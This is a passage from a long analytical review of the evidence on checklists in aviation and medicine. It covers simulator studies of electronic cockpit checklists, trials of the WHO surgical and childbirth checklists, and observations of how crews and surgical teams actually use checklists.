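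Shutting down the wrong engine is a commission error, and no checklist in the experiment called for it. Mosier and colleagues suggest that it happens because crews gather less information before acting as a procedure becomes more automatic. The crews that kept both engines running did talk more about the condition of the aircraft, which fits this explanation. But keeping both engines running could also have caused the extra discussion, because a crew with two damaged engines still running has more to talk about.

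Mosier and colleagues also compared crews that carried out steps from memory with crews that read them from the checklist. They suggest that working from memory discourages information gathering, much as the electronic list does. In the operating-room trial, people working from memory left steps out. Here the concern is that a crew that knows the steps by heart can carry them out quickly and correctly on the wrong engine. Reading from paper is slow, but in an ambiguous emergency the delay may give the crew time to notice that the instruments don't fit their first idea.

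Other results from the same flights favour the automatic checklist. Crews using it completed the After Start checklist significantly faster than either other group. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit also rated these crews better throughout, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating by the observer | Paper | Manual-sensed | Automatic-sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and decision-making | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
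| Workload management | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the engine shutdowns. The observer may have been rewarding smoothness, which is bound to improve when a checklist completes most of its own items. He could also see which checklist each crew had, so his expectations may have influenced the scores. Equally, the ratings may be right and the difference in engine shutdowns may be due to chance. With only four crews per group, the study was too small to show which explanation is correct.

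Segal analysed how the pilots watched each other, which neither the ratings nor the error counts would capture. On each leg one pilot flew while the other ran the checklist. In nine of the twelve crews, when one pilot touched the display, the other looked across at it more often than chance would predict. Pilots flying with the manual-sensed list spent significantly more time looking at their colleague's display than those in the other two groups. Reaching out to touch an item evidently shows the other pilot what is happening without either of them speaking. The automatic version removes much of this movement, so it may weaken the second pilot's check as well as the first's.

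The pilots also knew they were in an experiment, with cameras behind them and an observer in the cockpit. People probably check more carefully when they know someone is watching, so the study may understate how readily crews accept a green mark on a routine flight. The pilots had also used the new checklists for only one day. A crew that has seen thousands of correct green marks over several years has far more reason to stop checking, though it has also had more chances to learn where the system goes wrong.

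## Before-and-after studies and randomised trials in hospitals

Researchers in the simulator trials counted missed steps, which checklists usually reduced. Hospital studies can also count infections, complications and deaths, but hospitals usually change other things when they adopt a checklist. The results of two of the best-known studies seem to conflict. Deaths after surgery fell by nearly half when eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist. In northern India, birth attendants given a checklist and months of coaching carried out many more of the recommended steps, but their patients did no better.

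### What each design can show

A before-and-after study compares patients treated before a hospital adopted a checklist with patients treated afterwards. If the hospital also bought better monitors or began operating on healthier patients, the comparison mixes those effects with the checklist's. Hospitals also tend to start safety programmes after a bad spell, and many bad spells would have ended anyway. Researchers can guard against these problems by measuring outcomes for years beforehand to see whether they were already improving, or by following similar hospitals that never adopted the checklist.

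In a randomised trial, researchers assign the checklist at random, so other changes should affect the groups with and without it about equally. Randomising individual patients is difficult because a team that has used the checklist will remember it when treating patients assigned to go without it. Researchers therefore often randomise clusters, such as whole wards or hospitals. A cluster trial needs more patients because those treated in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information.

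A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every cluster starts without the checklist and ends with it, and researchers randomise only the order in which they switch. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* uses a Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist as its example. Suppose three surgical units take part for a year. None uses the list in the first quarter, and one more unit, chosen at random, starts using it in each of the next three quarters. In the third quarter, two units have the list and one doesn't, so researchers can compare them over the same months. But the quarters with the list fall, on average, five months later than the quarters without it, so the analysis still has to allow for any general improvement during the year.

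A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for deaths runs from a 20% fall to a 5% rise, the study has not shown a benefit, but a useful one is still possible.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

In 2004, intensive-care units across Michigan began a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes placed in a large vein. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results in 2006. Infections fell by 66% across 103 units in 67 hospitals, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a Spanish study that looks back at such programmes. AHRQ notes that many units went months without one of these infections.

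The checklist was only part of the programme. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each unit formed a team with a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. The teams had to take both cultural and technical measures, and their leaders had coaching, regular conference calls and state-wide meetings twice a year. The 66% therefore reflects the whole programme and anything else that changed in Michigan's hospitals over the same period.

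England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan, which Bion and colleagues reported in 2013. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but units varied widely in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. Such data can't fully separate a real fall in infections from a change in how units looked for them.

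*Explaining Matching Michigan*, for which researchers spent time in the English units, gives another reason for caution. It covers 17 participating units and two outside the programme. Wherever the researchers observed staff, including in the two outside units, staff knew the recommended practices and widely used them. In 11 of the participating units, collecting infection data was the main or only response to the programme. Much of the good practice evidently came from something other than the programme.

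Counting infections may itself reduce them. The Spanish study cites American work from 1985 in which intensive surveillance and control programmes cut hospital infections by up to 30%. If measuring and reporting alone had achieved all of that in Michigan, the rest of the programme would still have had to halve the remaining infections (0.34 ÷ 0.70 = 0.49). In Spain's own programme, which ran in 192 units, the risk fell by 50% in 18 months. These programmes probably prevented many infections, but it is unknown how many of those the checklist prevented.

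Catheter infections are also well suited to a checklist. AHRQ attributes the success partly to strong evidence for every item on the list, and an unwashed hand can directly contaminate a catheter.

### The WHO surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team confirms the items aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity, allergies and airway, among other things. Before the first incision, all team members introduce themselves by name and role, discuss expected difficulties, and confirm that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

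Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded 3,733 operations before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. A simple calculation from these figures gives a relative fall of 47% in deaths (confidence interval about 18% to 65%) and 36% in complications (about 26% to 45%).

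The result held when Haynes and colleagues left out any one hospital, or allowed for the type of surgery or whether an observer was in the room. The effect was weaker in rich countries, where the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In hospitals in lower-income countries, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

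Every hospital in the study had the checklist during the second period, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Each hospital also had a local leader, the backing of its administration and a full-time data collector, and the research team told local leaders about deficiencies in their baseline results before the checklist was introduced. A hospital that learns it often gives antibiotics late may correct this even without a checklist.

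Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) quotes Atul Gawande, the senior author: "There should be no time wasted in introducing these checklists." Four countries had already set up nationwide programmes. This rapid adoption soon made it hard for researchers to find comparison hospitals.

Moore and colleagues (2021) later studied patients in Auckland, one of the eight sites. They compared 9,475 patients from the 18 months before the checklist with 10,589 treated afterwards, as *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) describes. Later patients spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days, but deaths did not differ significantly. Outcomes in Auckland improved throughout 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the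 checklist, so part of the difference in a short before-and-after comparison would reflect this trend rather than the checklist.

### Surgery across whole health systems

After Ontario required its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients from before the change with 106,370 from after it. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

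Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8% in relative terms, and the reported p-value of 0.13 implies a confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but it almost certainly didn't cut deaths by nearly half, the fall seen in the eight hospitals. A real effect as large as the 36.6% relative fall that Ramsay and colleagues reported for Scotland in 2019 would also be very hard to reconcile with the Canadian data.

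Scotland and Ontario both have large, well-equipped public health systems, so differences in wealth probably don't explain the gap. A mandate can ensure that hospitals report using a checklist without ensuring that teams use it carefully, while a slower national effort may change more of what surgeons do. Other causes could also have contributed more to the improvement in Scotland than in Ontario. Neither study was randomised, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

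Qaiser and colleagues summarise several more comparisons. In Chile, Lacassie and colleagues matched 29,250 pairs of patients from before and after the checklist, and deaths fell from 0.82% to 0.65%. In Switzerland, Lübbeke and colleagues found that deaths rose from 4.3% of 609 patients to 5.8% of 1,818, though chance could explain the rise. Jammer and colleagues studied 45,591 patients who had surgery in 28 European countries during a single week. Patients exposed to a checklist had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 (0.58 to 0.85), where 1 would mean no difference. Because all the operations took place in the same week, a trend over the years can't explain the difference. But hospitals that used checklists may also have had more nurses or better intensive care, and statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured.

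The Dutch SURPASS checklist, which de Vries and colleagues tested in 2010, is much longer and covers care before, during and after the operation. Qaiser and colleagues note that this makes it hard to isolate the operating room's contribution. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, later tested SURPASS together with the WHO list in Norway, again without randomising.

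### Randomised trials of the surgical checklist

Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties adopted the WHO checklist in random order. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes the trial's results for 4,475 procedures. Total complications, infections, bleeding, heart and lung complications, and unplanned returns to the operating room all fell significantly, but deaths did not.

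The trial is better evidence than any of the before-and-after studies, but its comparison is not fully randomised. In the periods when a unit was supposed to use the checklist, the researchers left out the 25.6% of procedures that did not comply with it, and they didn't examine why. If teams skip the checklist mostly in rushed or difficult cases, leaving those cases out makes the checklist look effective even if it does nothing.

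A made-up example shows roughly how large this bias could be. Suppose that a quarter of operations are difficult and have a 20% complication rate, and the rest have a rate of 8%, so the overall rate is 11%. If teams skip the checklist in all the difficult cases and the researchers drop these from the checklist group, that group has a rate of 8%, and complications seem to have fallen by more than a quarter. The actual bias in Norway could be smaller or in the opposite direction, because the checklist group had more emergency surgery, which usually carries a higher risk.

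*Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* notes that Haukeland University Hospital, where the trial took place, combined the checklist with a broader patient safety programme. Staff ratings of teamwork and of managers' support for safety improved between 2009 and 2017. If the programme reached all units at the same time, the stepped design can separate its effects from the checklist's only to the extent that the analysis adjusts for changes over time.

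Chaudhary and colleagues (2015) randomised 700 individual patients at one Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding, and abdominal and wound complications were significantly lower in the checklist group. Total complications, sepsis, length of stay, and lung, kidney and heart complications did not differ significantly. It is odd for deaths to fall when total complications don't, and in a trial this small, with at least eleven outcomes, a few significant differences can arise by chance. The patients didn't know their group, but the surgical teams did. Habits from the checklist may have spread to operations in the other group, which would hide part of the effect. Staff may also have taken more care with patients in the checklist group, which would exaggerate it.

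### What the reviews of surgical checklists add

Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, found three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist and rated their quality. The three estimates for deaths are similar. Abbott and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and got an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.62 to 0.92). Bergs and colleagues pooled seven studies, none of them randomised, and got a risk ratio of 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98). White and colleagues also got 0.77 (0.67 to 0.89). A risk ratio of 0.77 means 23% fewer deaths, and an odds ratio means nearly the same thing when deaths are rare.

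González Mariño nevertheless rated confidence in all three reviews as critically low, the bottom grade on AMSTAR 2, a standard instrument for assessing how well reviews were done. The rating reflected flaws in how the reviewers combined results and how they dealt with publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are never published. It means that the pooled figures are not a reliable summary of the research, not that the checklist is ineffective. Pooling also can't remove a bias that most of the studies share. If hospitals were improving anyway, every before-and-after study tends to overstate the benefit, and so does the average.

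The studies also disagree too much for one average to be very informative. In the analysis by Abbott and colleagues, 87% of the variation in the results for deaths reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. These differences may come from the hospitals, the patients, or how staff used the list, and the pooled ratio of 0.75 doesn't describe any particular setting.

Qaiser and colleagues are more positive. They report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies and conclude that the checklist improves surgical outcomes. But this count gives a tiny fall the same weight as a large one. The one exception is presumably the Swiss study, where deaths rose, so Ontario's insignificant change must be among the 12 studies where deaths fell.

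*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* (Ko, Turner and Finnigan, 2011) searched for randomised trials of hospital checklists published before September 2009 and found only limited evidence that the checklists worked. By then countries were already adopting the surgical list. González Mariño thinks randomised trials of it are now inadvisable because so many hospitals use it. Researchers can still randomise how hospitals introduce the list or what they add to it. A stepped-wedge trial in Norway has tested a checklist that patients themselves use before an operation. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, a 2026 sub-study of 700 patients, found no difference in how well they understood and used health information. This outcome is only indirectly related to complications or deaths, and the result gives little reason to expect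 a large effect on either.

### Intensive care in Brazil and childbirth in India

The CHECKLIST-ICU trial (2016) tested a daily checklist in Brazilian intensive-care units, together with goal setting and prompts to clinicians. *Impact of random safety analyses on structure, process and outcome indicators* reports that the package did not reduce deaths in hospital or improve other clinical outcomes. The same paper objects that death rates in these units were high, that each unit contributed few patients, and that staff work differently in Europe, which are reasonable limits on how widely the result applies. Still, since the package as a whole had no effect on these outcomes, the checklist probably had no large effect either. A success would have been harder to interpret, because any part of the package could have caused it.

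The largest randomised trial is BetterBirth, which tested the WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist in Uttar Pradesh, India. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) report it in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*. They matched 120 public birth facilities into 60 pairs by region, size and staffing, then randomly assigned one facility in each pair to the programme. Over eight months, coaches made an average of 42 day-long visits to each facility in the programme to help staff use the checklist and solve problems. The programme did not supply clinical training or medicines.

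Independent nurses observed births at 15 of the pairs. After two months, attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% in the uncoached facilities. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

Semrau and colleagues then followed up 157,145 mothers and newborns, nearly everyone who had agreed to take part. The main outcome was a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby within seven days, or a severe complication in the mother. It occurred in 15.1% of births in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others, a risk ratio of 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18). None of the secondary outcomes differed either.

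The interval is wide despite the large number of births because outcomes varied up to tenfold between facilities. It extends to a 17% reduction, so the data don't rule out the 15% reduction that the researchers had planned to detect. Most of the recorded events were complications that mothers reported themselves, which affected about 12% of them, while stillbirths and early newborn deaths came to 47 per 1,000 births. Deaths on their own also showed no difference, so there is no sign that the more common complications hid a benefit of the checklist.

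*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) pooled BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. The checklist raised adherence to 15 practices by 24 percentage points (22 to 27), but deaths in the full sample did not differ significantly. India contributed 95% of the mothers and babies, so the pooled result for deaths mostly reflects BetterBirth.

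Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a more hopeful result, that in facilities and months with observers present, there were 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births where staff had the checklist (1.1 to 18.5). This is a very large effect, given an average of 16.1 per 1,000 at the start of the trials, and it comes from facilities that the researchers chose for convenience or because they had enough births. Semrau and colleagues had earlier compared Indian facilities with and without observers and found no difference in the programme's effect. Kaplan and colleagues concede that they can't yet say which practices would prevent stillbirths, since the last two parts of the checklist come after the birth. Their group includes members of the original trial teams, who had the best access to the data but also a stake in the checklist. Another randomised trial is under way in sub-Saharan Africa.

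The table sets the main studies side by side. Intervals marked "about" are calculated from the published figures and ignore differences between hospitals.

| Study | Comparison | Main result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2006 | 103 intensive-care units, before and after | Catheter infections down 66% |
| England, 2009–2011 | Adult intensive-care units, before and after | Catheter infections down 60% |
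| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | Deaths down 47% (about 18% to 65%) |
| Ontario, 2014 | 109,341 patients before, 106,370 after | Deaths down 8% (about 19% down to 3% up) |
| Europe, 2015 | 45,591 patients, with and without a checklist | Odds ratio for death 0.71 (0.58 to 0.85) |
| Chile, 2016 | 29,250 matched pairs, before and after | Deaths down 21% (about 4% to 34%) |
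| Scotland, 2019 | National hospital admissions, before and after | Deaths down 36.6% |
| Auckland, 2021 | 9,475 patients before, 10,589 after | One more day alive and out of hospital; no significant change in deaths |
| Norway, 2015 | Stepped-wedge trial, 4,475 procedures | Fewer complications; no significant change in deaths |
| India, one hospital, 2015 | 700 patients randomised | Fewer deaths; no change in total complications |
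| Brazil, 2016 | Trial of a package in intensive care | No fall in deaths |
| BetterBirth, 2017 | 157,145 mothers and newborns, 120 facilities randomised | Risk ratio for death or severe complication 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) |

### Low fidelity and background trends

One explanation for the disappointing results is that staff didn't use the checklist consistently. In BetterBirth, attendants in the coached facilities used the list at admission in 56.8% of observed births after two months, but in only 17.4% once the coaching had stopped. Bergs and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well staff complied with the surgical checklist and how far complications fell, but they had only seven studies, and hospitals whose staff comply with a checklist probably do other things well too.

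Semrau and colleagues separately analysed the period when BetterBirth's coaching was most intense and found no difference in patient outcomes, which suggests that low fidelity was not the whole explanation. Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Unpacking the null*, found a possible exception among the facilities with the fewest births. During intensive coaching, the estimated rate of stillbirths and early newborn deaths there was 17 per 1,000 with the programme (11.7 to 24.8) and 38 without it (31.6 to 44.8). Attendants with fewer patients may have had more time to learn 28 unfamiliar practices.

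This result is a good reason to run a new trial in small facilities, but it isn't evidence that the checklist saves lives there. Delaney and colleagues looked for it after the trial had failed, and the advantage disappeared once the coaching tapered off. They also left out women and babies whom staff had referred to other hospitals. If coaching changed whom the staff referred, the remaining patients were no longer comparable.

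Background trends probably explain much of the improvement credited to checklists. Auckland's outcomes improved for years both before and after the checklist was introduced, and English intensive-care units outside Matching Michigan were already using the recommended practices. Randomised trials had more mixed results than the before-and-after studies, as one would expect if trends had inflated the earlier figures. However, the trials also took place in different settings and tested different lists, so study design may not be the only reason for the difference. Trends also don't easily account for the whole fall in the eight hospitals, because most sites collected each set of data within three months.

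### A list that came with training and teamwork

Charles Bosk and colleagues, including Pronovost himself, argued in 2009 that the story of the simple checklist misrepresented what happened in Michigan. In their view, a checklist can't solve a problem that lies in how people work together. In 2015, Ken Catchpole and Stephanie Russ similarly warned against treating a checklist as a simple fix for a complex system. AHRQ now also says that staff have to change how they work as a group, and that poor preparation and monitoring may explain why results in ordinary hospitals are often disappointing.

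One study that Qaiser and colleagues summarise roughly separates the effect of training from that of the checklist. Bliss and colleagues (2012) gave surgical teams three one-hour training sessions. Adverse events occurred in 23.6% of 2,079 earlier operations, 15.9% of 246 operations by trained teams without the checklist, and 8.2% of 73 operations by trained teams with it. On these figures, training and the checklist each account for half of the improvement. But the last group had only six patients with adverse events, and the difference between the last two groups could just about be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that training and the checklist together helped than that the checklist added anything to the training.

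Defenders of the surgical checklist accept much of the criticism but attribute uneven results to how hospitals introduce it. William Berry and colleagues, including Gawande and Haynes, make this argument in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, where they call the checklist proven. They designed a twelve-part programme for South Carolina to change how teams behave. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so any later difference in deaths is hard to interpret because the most motivated hospitals may already have been improving.

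This defence is plausible, but if people blame every failure on the way a checklist was introduced, no result could show that a checklist doesn't work. To test the claim, researchers have to define good implementation beforehand, provide it, and then measure the outcome. BetterBirth came close to doing this. It delivered nearly all the planned visits, involved local managers, gave staff feedback and greatly increased the number of steps they performed. Patients still didn't benefit, so a lack of coaching and attention from managers can't explain every failure.

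### Steps that do not drive the outcome

A checklist can prevent only the harm that comes from missed steps. If missing the steps on the list causes a share *f* of all complications, and the checklist prevents a share *c* of those misses, complications fall by at most *f × c*. The real fall may be smaller, because a step may not always work when someone performs it.

In the eight surgical hospitals, Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The share of patients for whom staff missed at least one of these steps fell by about a third, from 65.8% to 43.3%. They cite evidence that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable. If omissions caused exactly that half, cutting them by a third would lower complications by about 17%, but complications fell by 36%. The six steps therefore seem too few to explain the whole improvement.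 Some of the rest may have come from parts of the checklist that nobody measured, especially the team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had routinely held before. Other changes in the hospitals could also have contributed.

BetterBirth had the opposite pattern: the programme removed a larger share of omissions than in the surgical study, but the outcome didn't change. At two months, attendants left out 27% of essential practices in the coached facilities and 58% in the others, a reduction of about half. Either the omitted steps caused little of the harm, or performing them wasn't enough to prevent it.

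Blood pressure checks show how the second can happen. Attendants measure blood pressure partly to detect pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that magnesium sulphate can treat. The programme led them to measure it much more often, but they gave no more magnesium sulphate. Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, counted seven doses in 3,274 observed births. A reading can't help the mother unless someone acts on it. The facilities also performed almost no caesarean sections, and hand hygiene reached only 35% even with coaching.

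One result from the same analysis seems to favour the checklist. Each additional practice performed at a birth was associated with 22% lower odds that a liveborn baby would die within a week (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.71 to 0.85), although no single practice was clearly linked to fewer deaths. Semrau and colleagues take this as a sign that adherence is a valid measure of good care, but they warn that the causal links are complex.

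The trial suggests that most of this association isn't causal, because the coached facilities didn't have far fewer early deaths than the uncoached ones. At two months, coached attendants performed about 5.6 more of the 18 practices per birth. If each practice cut the odds of early death by 22%, the coached facilities should have had only about a quarter as many of these deaths (0.78^5.6 = 0.25). The smaller gap at 12 months, about 3.2 practices, would still have cut them by more than half.

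Part of the association is reverse causation, because staff often don't weigh a dying baby or put it to the breast. Newborns who weren't weighed died three times as often as the others, although weighing doesn't save lives. Facilities where attendants do more of the steps may also have better staff or healthier patients. In either case, the number of completed steps is a useful sign of good care, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve outcomes.

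The researchers firmly reject the conclusion that the practices are worthless. They point out that each has its own supporting evidence, and that hand hygiene has been known to save mothers since the 1840s. This is fair, since a step can be necessary without being sufficient. A mother with severe bleeding needs someone to notice it, a drug in stock, an attendant who can give it correctly, and sometimes a surgeon within reach. The checklist helped much more with noticing the bleeding than with the other needs.

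## Observation of checklists, double checks and confirmations in daily use

After the coaches left the BetterBirth facilities, attendants used the childbirth checklist at admission in about one in six births. Most workplaces never have coaches, so a trial that has them can overstate how carefully people normally use a checklist. Observers of everyday work see something closer to normal practice, though their presence may still make people more careful.

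### Two studies from the cockpit jumpseat

For their 1990 NASA report, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews of one US airline on 72 flights, about 140 hours in all, from the spare seat in the cockpit. The crews did not know what the observers were looking for. Degani and Wiener also interviewed pilots from seven airlines. They didn't count errors, so their work is evidence of how checklists go wrong but not of how often they do.

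Challenge and response should make two pilots check each item. Degani and Wiener saw pilots read out the items without looking up from the card, while their colleagues gave the correct answer without looking at the instrument. This was most obvious before landing, when crews were busiest. Other crews read out several items together and then answered them in a row. A few pilots finished the list before looking round the cockpit to check their answers, which suggests that they didn't trust them.

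Nearly all the pilots in the interviews said the checklist often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Many had also misread a wrong setting as the right one. A pilot who has found the flap lever at 5 on hundreds of flights may see it there when it is at zero. Delta Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas in 1988 after taking off without its flaps extended, although the crew had run the checklist and given the proper answer for the flaps. On the cockpit recording, investigators measured less than a second between challenge and response, which left little time to check the flaps.

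Interruptions cause a different failure, because a paper card doesn't show where the crew stopped. Several airlines told pilots to call "hold" and name the item, but most of the pilots said they very rarely did. One crew stopped its engine-start checklist to wait for fuel, then missed the only fuel item on any of its checklists. During taxi the pilot glanced at the gauges, thought they looked about right, and didn't realise what had happened until the plane was at cruising altitude.

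In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The main tanks were empty. The centre tank held plenty of fuel, but its pumps were off. During take-off a knob had come off the autopilot and distracted both pilots, and the captain then called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer decided to do part of it and finish later. He thought afterwards that he had probably missed the pumps. The engines restarted at about 12,000 feet.

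One airline made its crews restart the list after any interruption, which is practical only for a short list. Ticking off items also helps. Degani and Wiener cite Swain and Guttman's estimates that nuclear plant operators omit 1% of items from a list without tick boxes and 0.3% from a list with them. On a 20-item list, tick boxes would therefore reduce the share of runs with at least one omission from 18% to 6%. Many pilots improvised by sliding a thumb down the card.

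*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) added the counts that the earlier study lacked. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899 deviations by the crews: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and each other, and 314 in operating the aircraft. The checklist deviations fell into six types.

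| How crews departed from the checklist procedure | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Used a do-confirm list as a read-do list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or answered it incompletely or in the wrong words | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad moment | 31 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the list | 13 |

An average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is low for the amount of checking involved. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, which would make the rate fewer than two deviations per hundred. Each item can go wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the rate per opportunity for error well below 1%.

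In the most common deviation, the crew went through the checklist without first doing the preparation it was meant to confirm. This can miss necessary steps, because a do-confirm list usually covers only the most critical ones. At one airline, the pilot preparing for descent had to scan the flight instruments for failure warnings, a step that was not on the card. A pilot who went straight to the card never made the scan and checked the listed items only once.

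Crews corrected only 18% of all deviations: 35% of those in operating the aircraft, 14% of those in using checklists and 6% of those in monitoring. When one pilot failed to call for a checklist, the other suggested it in 10 of 13 cases, but crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which they used a do-confirm list as a read-do list. A missing checklist is easier to notice because it leaves an obvious gap in the routine, whereas a badly done check sounds much like one done well.

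A second person also offers less protection when a junior checks a senior. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers at the controls, but monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1% of those made by captains. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about them.

Berman recorded even trivial deviations that a colleague might reasonably let pass, so the low correction rate is less alarming than it seems. In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of 518 deviations had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. About 9% left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

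Some of the ignored rules were serious, though. An aircraft is stable when its speed, path and settings are right for landing, and airlines require a crew to abandon the landing if the aircraft is not stable by a certain height. Nine flights reached that height still unstable, and only one crew abandoned the landing. The other eight landed after becoming stable between 200 and 900 feet. Nothing prevents a crew from breaking this rule, and a crew that breaks it and lands safely has less reason to follow it next time.

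Degani and Palmer worried that crews with electronic checklists would rely on the machine instead of looking for themselves. The same worry applies to a simple chime. Pilots had to call out when they were a thousand feet from their assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots failed to make the call on time in about a third of cases, often making it only after the chime prompted them. If a pilot has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should.

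Berman observed alone, so he couldn't measure how reliable his observations were, and he had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. He also saw checklists work. One captain forgot to tune his navigation radio, and the approach checklist revealed the error. On another flight, the first officer pointed at each overhead switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the switch.

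### Ticked boxes in the operating room

Hospitals usually consult their records to find out whether surgical teams use the checklist. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared a children's hospital's records with what observers saw before the first incision. The records showed that staff had completed the checklist every time, but teams typically carried out only four of its 13 checks. The researchers attributed the gap to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

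More than one hospital had this problem. Hospitals in Colorado had reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that staff used it inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found shortfalls in its use that varied by surgical specialty. In New Zealand, observers saw teams leave out the last part of the checklist almost every time. These omissions look like post-completion errors, since the operation is over by then.

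Even direct observation can overstate fidelity if the observer records only whether the team mentioned each item. The trade publication Periop Leader summarises an analysis of 591 operations that scored adherence and fidelity separately. Teams covered about 96% of the items, and this figure was practically the same in operations with and without delays. Fidelity, the share of items completed purposefully, was only 77.1% in operations with delays and 80.5% in those without. Half of the delays involved missing equipment, which a careful check before the incision could plausibly have revealed. However, the difference in fidelity is small, and a disorganised team might both check badly and forget equipment.

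Hospitals can improve checklist adherence considerably. The patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014) describes a children's hospital that raised it from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. At first, the hospital expected the surgeon to lead the checklist but had never specified what the surgeon should do. Staff then helped adapt the list to their needs, and the hospital clarified what each item meant and standardised how teams should run it.

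In *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012), van Klei, Hoff and colleagues examined whether patients do better when the surgical team completes the whole checklist. They used the records of 25,513 adults who had surgery at a Dutch hospital before or after it adopted the checklist. After adoption, teams completed every item for only 39% of patients, and they completed a median of 16 of the 22 items.

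Overall, the adjusted odds of death were 15% lower after the hospital adopted the checklist (odds ratio 0.85). Only patients with a fully completed checklist seemed to benefit (odds ratio 0.44). The odds ratios for patients with a partly completed checklist (1.09) or none (1.16) were not clearly different from 1.

This comparison does not establish that completing the checklist more than halves deaths. It has the same weakness as the Norwegian trial, because teams may skip items mostly in urgent cases, whose patients are more likely to die anyway. Hospital records rarely describe urgency and illness in enough detail for statistical adjustment to fully correct for them. A death during surgery can also leave the checklist incomplete, because the team may never reach the final part.

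The three odds ratios fit this explanation well. If low-risk patients tend to end up in the complete group, that group looks better than it should and the other two look worse, which is the pattern that van Klei and colleagues found. The overall figure of 0.85 is less vulnerable to this bias because it compares everyone before the change with everyone after it, although it has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study. It is also much closer than 0.44 to the other results for the surgical checklist.

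### Second nurses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. The check is independent if each nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without hearing the other's answer. It is primed if the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?"

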